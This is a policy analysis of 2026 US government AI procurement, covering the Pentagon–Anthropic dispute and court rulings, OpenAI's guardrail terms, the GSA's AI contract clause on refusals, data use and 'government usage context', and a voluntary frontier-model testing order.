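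OpenAI relies heavily on its safety stack, the technical guardrails it runs around the model. It says it provides the system only through the cloud, can update the classifiers that monitor use, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. These guardrails could block a forbidden use as it happens, which a contract clause cannot do, but they might also block a lawful one. The Pentagon could then cite its right to all lawful uses, and OpenAI could cite the "full discretion" it says it has over the safety stack. The public has not seen the terms that would settle the dispute.

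Tillipman infers the Pentagon's answer from the January memo, in which Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She reads this as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. The GSA has proposed a similar ban on refusals for civilian agencies. Altman's remarks suggest that OpenAI's position depends on the Pentagon's goodwill. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

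Tillipman wrote that the government accepted OpenAI's approach because it removed the risk of a vendor disabling the system during an operation, but that explanation now looks doubtful. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military had deployed it. The company could not alter the model, shut it down or see what users asked it. OpenAI, by its own account, can monitor use and update the classifiers. If the Pentagon feared a sudden interruption, OpenAI's arrangement was the riskier of the two. Tillipman had already observed on March 2 that OpenAI seemed to have kept considerable operational control.

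The court's finding also shows a weakness in the terms Anthropic wanted. Its two prohibitions were worded more strictly than OpenAI's, but it had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see whether the military was obeying them. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

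### The contracts behind the dispute

Tillipman described Anthropic's 2025 award as an other transaction agreement, but for the later deals she relied on press reports and noted that OpenAI had never identified the legal form of its deal. In September, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of documents the outlet obtained through a lawsuit.

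Under the July 2025 deals, all four companies agreed to build prototypes, which is one of the main purposes of other transaction agreements. The classified-network deal with OpenAI appears in an amended contract document dated February 27. If the original deal was an other transaction agreement, the amended one probably is too. But The Intercept refers to "contracts" and "agreements" without specifying their legal type, so its reporting is consistent with Tillipman's assumption but does not confirm it.

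The documents better support her complaint about secrecy. The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amendment. The Google and xAI documents contain no such section, although The Intercept was still waiting for the contracts covering their classified work. In two other documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals. Both parties said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. If that's true, OpenAI resisted a demand much like the one Tillipman had inferred from the memo. OpenAI also says the signed agreement bars using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions.

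Lawful-use terms have since spread. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed classified-network deals with seven companies and left out Anthropic, the German broadcaster DW reported. Oracle brought the number to eight, and the Pentagon described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

### Who should set the limits?

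Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation has a serious argument behind it, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work. The Pentagon's best evidence is a court declaration by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic. He said the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a prohibited use.

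That would be a poor way to run a military operation. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage limits, and the Pentagon could have used another supplier for the prohibited work. Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the prohibitions would have barred little that the Pentagon wanted to do, and the dispute was mainly about who decides what counts as surveillance or human involvement.

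Tillipman wants Congress and the courts, not vendors, to make that decision. Daniel Castro had argued for a similar solution the day before the ban. According to ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), a summary by a technology policy think tank, he wanted Congress to set statutory limits on military AI and the Pentagon to adopt a doctrine on human control, auditing and accountability.

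Unlike a contract, a statute applies to every vendor, and a contracting officer cannot amend it. But a statute would not by itself settle who interprets it. FISA and the Fourth Amendment are already public law, and Tillipman objects that under OpenAI's terms the Pentagon decides what they mean while the system is running. Congress would have to define the forbidden uses precisely and give somebody outside the Pentagon access to records of what the system did.

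Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defense technology company and a German reserve officer, is more optimistic about procurement. In *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement*, an article for West Point's Lieber Institute, she argues that governments should state their requirements before they award a contract, because engineers choose training data, testing methods and mechanisms for human oversight early, when changes are still cheap. She would exclude any product that doesn't comply with the law of war and give extra credit for features such as traceability and auditability. Suppliers would also have to accept new legal reviews when their systems change significantly. If several major buyers did this, companies might build the same standards into all their products.

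The two lawyers disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Allenhöfer considers binding regulation essential, and sees procurement partly as an interim measure and partly as a way to add detail that general rules lack. Tillipman wants agencies to negotiate better audit and testing terms. Procurement can be a good way for a government to control its suppliers, but it is a poor way to control the government itself. Allenhöfer's proposal needs a buyer that wants safeguards and has staff who can check them, and Hegseth used the same purchasing power to remove restrictions.

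### The rulings so far

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under a statute aimed at sabotage by adversaries. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also noted that on March 4, the day after Hegseth made the designation formal, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

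Her ruling did not affect the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and in early September Michael said that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk. The federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend that designation, and on September 25 the court upheld it two to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

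At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough reason to see a risk, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin had treated the stated distrust as a cover for punishing criticism. All AI models like Anthropic's are unpredictable, so under the appeals judges' approach much depends on whether officials trust the company. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

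Neither court decided what OpenAI's surveillance clause means or how a vendor could enforce a usage limit. Even Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes. But the appeals decision makes Tillipman's March warning more plausible, because a company that refuses the Pentagon's terms now risks being excluded as well as losing one contract.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) predicted on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases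 since 2018.

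## The civilian AI contract clause and voluntary model testing

While the Pentagon was removing vendors' restrictions, the GSA was writing AI rules for civilian contracts. On March 6, 2026, it proposed clause 552.239-7001 for the Multiple Award Schedule, its government-wide program for buying commercial products and services. The draft covered data, testing, refusals, foreign components and political bias, and it overrode any conflicting vendor policy.

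### Governing a purchase or controlling a product

In *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) welcomed much of what the GSA wanted. The draft gave agencies rights to test systems and to take their data elsewhere in open formats. It also barred vendors from using government data to train models for other customers or to inform their own sales and strategy.

That last restriction addresses what Tillipman calls informational advantage, which is what a vendor learns about the government from how officials use its system. A vendor needs some operational data, such as response times and crash reports, to keep the service running. But use also leaves what she calls "data dust", the traces of what officials ask and which answers they accept or reject. A company could use these traces to predict what an agency will buy next and adjust its prices and bids to match.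 Some vendors compared the restriction to giving a chef fine ingredients and then making the chef forget every recipe. Tillipman replied that the recipes come from government work and could give the chef an unfair advantage in later competitions. She conceded, however, that the restriction also covered routine exchanges that look like any other customer's.

She objected that the draft moved from governance to control. She uses "governance" for terms that protect the buyer's ability to see what it is buying, test it, leave the vendor, and keep its data, and "control" for terms that dictate how the vendor builds and runs its own product. Requiring open data formats is governance because it lets an agency leave. The draft also banned proprietary technologies that create dependence on a vendor, which she considered control because it restricted the product's design.

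She applied the same distinction to ownership. The draft automatically gave the government any rights a contractor acquired in improvements or feedback derived from government data. Tillipman thought limits on use, backed by audits, would work better, since a vendor can rarely separate out what it learns from usage patterns and hand it over.

### Refusals and the companies underneath

The draft prohibited AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". It targeted vendors' safety stacks and did not require vendors to retrain their models. Tillipman recalled that ChatGPT had refused to tell her whether needles or a device were better for piercing a child's ears. Some refusals only protect a company's reputation, and removing them would not make the answers the government receives less accurate. Others exist because the company doesn't trust the model's answers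 on subjects such as medicine and law.

The draft separately required truthful outputs. A vendor might breach that requirement by removing a refusal of the second kind, or breach the ban on refusals by keeping it. The draft also did not specify who would bear the loss if an agency relied on a wrong answer presented as certain.

A vendor could try to satisfy both duties by having the model answer and state its uncertainty, which the draft's principles also called for. But that works only if the model can flag the answers that are likely to be wrong, and vendors often add refusals because they doubt it can.

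Tillipman's other main example is a small company selling a document analysis tool built on Claude. The company may provide little more than an interface to Anthropic's model, but the draft made it responsible for Anthropic's compliance. It might have no contract with Anthropic beyond a standard access agreement, and no practical way to check what Anthropic did. If it wrongly certified compliance, it could face a False Claims Act suit, and a whistleblower would probably sue the small company because it holds the government contract.

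The GSA had a good reason for the rule, because a contract that binds only the company whose name is on the product leaves out the developer that controls most of the risk. But the GSA already negotiates directly with the large developers through OneGov, so it is better placed than a small reseller to get commitments from them.

Tillipman also presents what she considers the strongest defense of the draft, which is that most agencies lack the technical and contractual skill to use lighter tools, such as audits and tailored terms, so a strict default may be the only way to protect them. She replies that the government should build that skill instead of using one overloaded clause to make up for the lack of it. The draft let agencies adjust some sections in individual orders, but she expected most to accept the standard terms. She also thought smaller AI companies would bear a disproportionate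 share of the cost.

Her reply is right about the long run but offers little help to an agency that must sign a contract this year. In 2024 she opposed frameworks that added work for contracting officers, and a default that the GSA writes once adds less work than terms each officer has to negotiate. This argument for a default is strongest for simple prohibitions, such as the ban on reusing data, which at least make the vendor ask permission. It is much weaker for a political neutrality requirement, because agency staff still have to judge whether an answer is neutral.

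### What a spike in activity reveals

The GSA published a revised draft on June 17. It dropped both the ban on refusals and a license to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), an alert from Jenner & Block, Tillipman's former law firm. The draft replaced a ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize the use" of American models. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the draft also protected contractors' trade secrets and gave them written notice and a chance to fix political bias before termination.

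Tillipman called this a dramatic improvement. Her remaining complaint, in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (2026), was that the clause did not define "government usage context". The clause protected "government data", which included logs and other records that a system generates during use. It excluded technical data about the system, but only if that data contained no government information and no government usage context. Most of the clause's data protections did not apply to an excluded log. The contractor would be the first to decide whether a log was excluded. It would do so inside its own systems, and nothing required it to record the decision. An agency could request existing documents, but it was unlikely to ask about a decision it did not know had been made.

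The common promise not to train on a customer's data doesn't solve this problem, because a company can keep that promise and still study when and how customers use the product.

She proposed a definition based on three questions:

1. Does the information exist in this form because the government used the system under the contract?
2. Does it reveal how the government works, and not only how the system performed?
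3. If no single record does so, do the records together reasonably support a material inference about the government's nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods?

One of Tillipman's examples of a potentially revealing record is a spike in activity at a single agency. Suppose a vendor's logs show that one agency's use of a chatbot tripled in a week. The agency's use created that record, but whether it describes the vendor's system or the agency's workload depends on the detail in the log. A figure for the total load on the vendor's servers describes the system, but adding the agency's name and the date to a usage figure would make it a description of the agency's workload.

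Even if the spike alone reveals little, it may still meet the definition under the third question. If other logs show that most of the extra requests used a tool for drafting solicitations, the vendor could infer that the agency was preparing an unannounced purchase. The vendor could still add servers to handle the demand, as part of performing the contract, but it could not pass the information to its sales team. Under the June draft, a vendor might have classed the same log as a performance metric and treated it as unprotected.

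The third question is the hardest to apply, because whether a record is protected depends on what else the vendor holds. Tillipman proposes asking in advance what a planned stream of data could reasonably reveal. She left the GSA to decide whether to judge the records of one agency or of the whole government, and how significant an inference must be to count.

A definition would still leave open how to treat general lessons. A vendor might study where officials abandon a task, improve the tool for them, and learn a design principle that would help every customer. Tillipman suggested borrowing from the rules on organizational conflicts of interest. If the same staff worked on government data and the commercial product, the GSA could infer misuse. The company could rebut this with dated product plans or proof that separate teams did the work.

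### Contractors' objections and the final text

Companies sent most of their complaints about the June draft in a round of more than 75 comments. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir wanted the GSA to withdraw the rule, and argued that a company offering other firms' models on its platform could not take responsibility for how those models behave. Tillipman made a similar objection about the small vendor, although Palantir is a large company with far more bargaining power. Nvidia raised the reverse problem, arguing that the publisher of a freely downloadable model could not accept the duties the draft assigned to it because it may never see government data or have any relationship with the buyer.

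The Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, welcomed stronger protection for contractors' intellectual property but wanted the GSA to narrow its claims to data and provide a phased timeline (PSC 2026). The law firm Venable pointed out in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* that the draft did not define when a model "processed" government data or when AI was merely "incidental" to a purchase, a word Tillipman had also criticized. She and the contractors both wanted clear limits, but many contractors also wanted looser ones.

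The GSA issued the clause's final text in late September as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing policy before formal rulemaking. The text now defines "government usage context." According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the term covers records that exist because the government used the model under the contract. The records must also either reveal how the government works or support, alone or together, a material inference about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods.

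| Issue | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts involving AI capabilities | Language models processing government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Companies beneath the contractor | Contractor answers for every provider | Separate duties for four kinds of provider | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
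| Political bias | "Commercial efforts" to comply with neutrality principles | Must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Government usage context | Undefined | Undefined | Defined |

Tillipman had proposed her test in July at a public listening session held at her law school. The final definition follows it so closely that her influence seems likely, though the GSA has credited stakeholder feedback only in general terms. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that she was "obviously thrilled" with the added clarity and greeted the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" with "hallelujah". But the definition leaves the meaning of "material" open to argument, and it does not by itself establish what a contractor must show when an agency challenges the contractor's classification of a record.

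The small vendor's position improved too. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the vendor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and that the duties passed down to them apply only if they handle government data. Nvidia had asked for duties to "follow the data". However, publishers that release only a model's weights, the numerical values learned in training, do not get the exception from foreign-control terms that fully open models receive.

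The final text keeps some of the control that Tillipman criticized. The government may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend use of a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objected that nobody knows what counts as ideological content. The text limits the financial threat to contractors by capping the decommissioning costs they owe after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order.

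According to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), the clause took effect on October 19 and formal rulemaking is still to come. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Tillipman expected other agencies to use it as a template. Zava recommends that private companies borrow its combination of advance notice of model changes, access to the new model and tests run by the buyer, but one blogger's recommendation is only weak evidence of wider influence.

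### How voluntary testing could become compulsory

The executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the most capable models, regardless of who buys them. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". By its own terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

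In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) argued that federal purchasing could make testing compulsory anyway. OpenAI said within days that it would participate. The big developers all want federal business, and they had watched the government try to exclude Anthropic after a contract dispute. Tillipman described three ways in which participation could become a condition of sale:

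1. **Congress** could write it into purchasing law. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act did this for accessibility by requiring agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Companies then found it cheaper to build one accessible product for everyone.
2. **The executive branch** could turn the order into guidance, acquisition rules and contract clauses. The "unbiased AI" requirement took this route. The Energy Department made compliance "material" to award and payment, and its clause binds subcontractors at every level.
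3. **Individual agencies** could reward participation when they score bids, or consider it in a responsibility determination. Prime contractors could also demand it from their suppliers. This would need no new law or regulation.

At first an agency might only give a bidder credit for having its model tested. Once most serious bidders were having their models tested, the agency could make testing a minimum requirement.

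Tillipman's main precedent is FedRAMP, the federal cloud security program. It began as White House guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services and became a practical necessity for companies selling them. Congress later wrote it into law. Agencies relied on it because most could not repeat a full security review for every purchase. They are even less able to assess the hacking abilities of a new AI model, so a central test would appeal to them.

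The comparison with FedRAMP has a limit, which Tillipman partly acknowledges. FedRAMP authorization means that a service meets a security standard, while a "covered" designation is closer to a warning, because it marks a model as capable enough to need special handling. An agency would have little reason to demand the designation itself. Participation in the tests would be the useful credential, but it is weaker evidence than FedRAMP authorization that a product is safe to buy.

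### A public standard or a classified one

FedRAMP also had public requirements. Under the June order, a company could lose a sale because of a benchmark it cannot see, and in a bid protest it might be able to challenge the terms of the solicitation but not the benchmark behind them. Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay secret, because developers would otherwise train their models to pass. She objects to keeping the standard secret as well and to leaving companies without a meaningful way to challenge a designation.

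Tillipman would assign the public standards to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would publish a common method and accredit outside testers, and the NSA would supply classified threat information in a confidential annex. CAISI and its predecessor had tested models under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing on its assessments while they carried out the order.

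The case for the NSA is that it understands advanced hacking better than a standards office does, and Tillipman admits that CAISI lacks the money and statutory backing for the larger role. To avoid giving one institution access to every unreleased model, she would spread the tests among accredited assessors. That would reduce dependence on one agency, but it would also create more places from which a model could leak. The better argument for CAISI is fairness in the market. If a test affects who can sell to the government, companies and courts need to know what it measures.

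### After the August deadline

The White House finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and announced this on August 3. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it had classified the benchmarks and thresholds and withheld the framework document, which was not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had also not disclosed when companies would start using the framework. It had still not released the document on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

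Tillipman's warning about secrecy has therefore proved largely correct. The evidence for her prediction about sales is more indirect. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that large technology companies were pitching safety measures to keep getting federal contracts. This supports her account of why companies cooperate, but it does not show that an agency has required testing or given bidders credit for it. Officials also said in August that the government would review only closed models for now. That would make a general testing requirement hard to apply to vendors of open models, although an agency could still favor a closed model because the government had tested it.

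The timeline of the "unbiased AI" rule suggests that it is too early to judge. President Trump signed the order behind the rule in July 2025, the GSA proposed contract language eight months later, and the clause took effect fifteen months after the signing. At the same pace, a first draft of a testing clause would appear around February 2027. After companies and civil liberties groups read the drafts of the "unbiased AI" clause and objected, its requirement also became much weaker, changing from a duty to "ensure" neutrality to one of "reasonable efforts". Outsiders cannot raise similar objections to a testing framework they have not seen. If every major developer keeps volunteering, agencies may never need to put a testing requirement in writing, which would make it difficult to tell the unofficial mandate Tillipman describes from ordinary cooperation.
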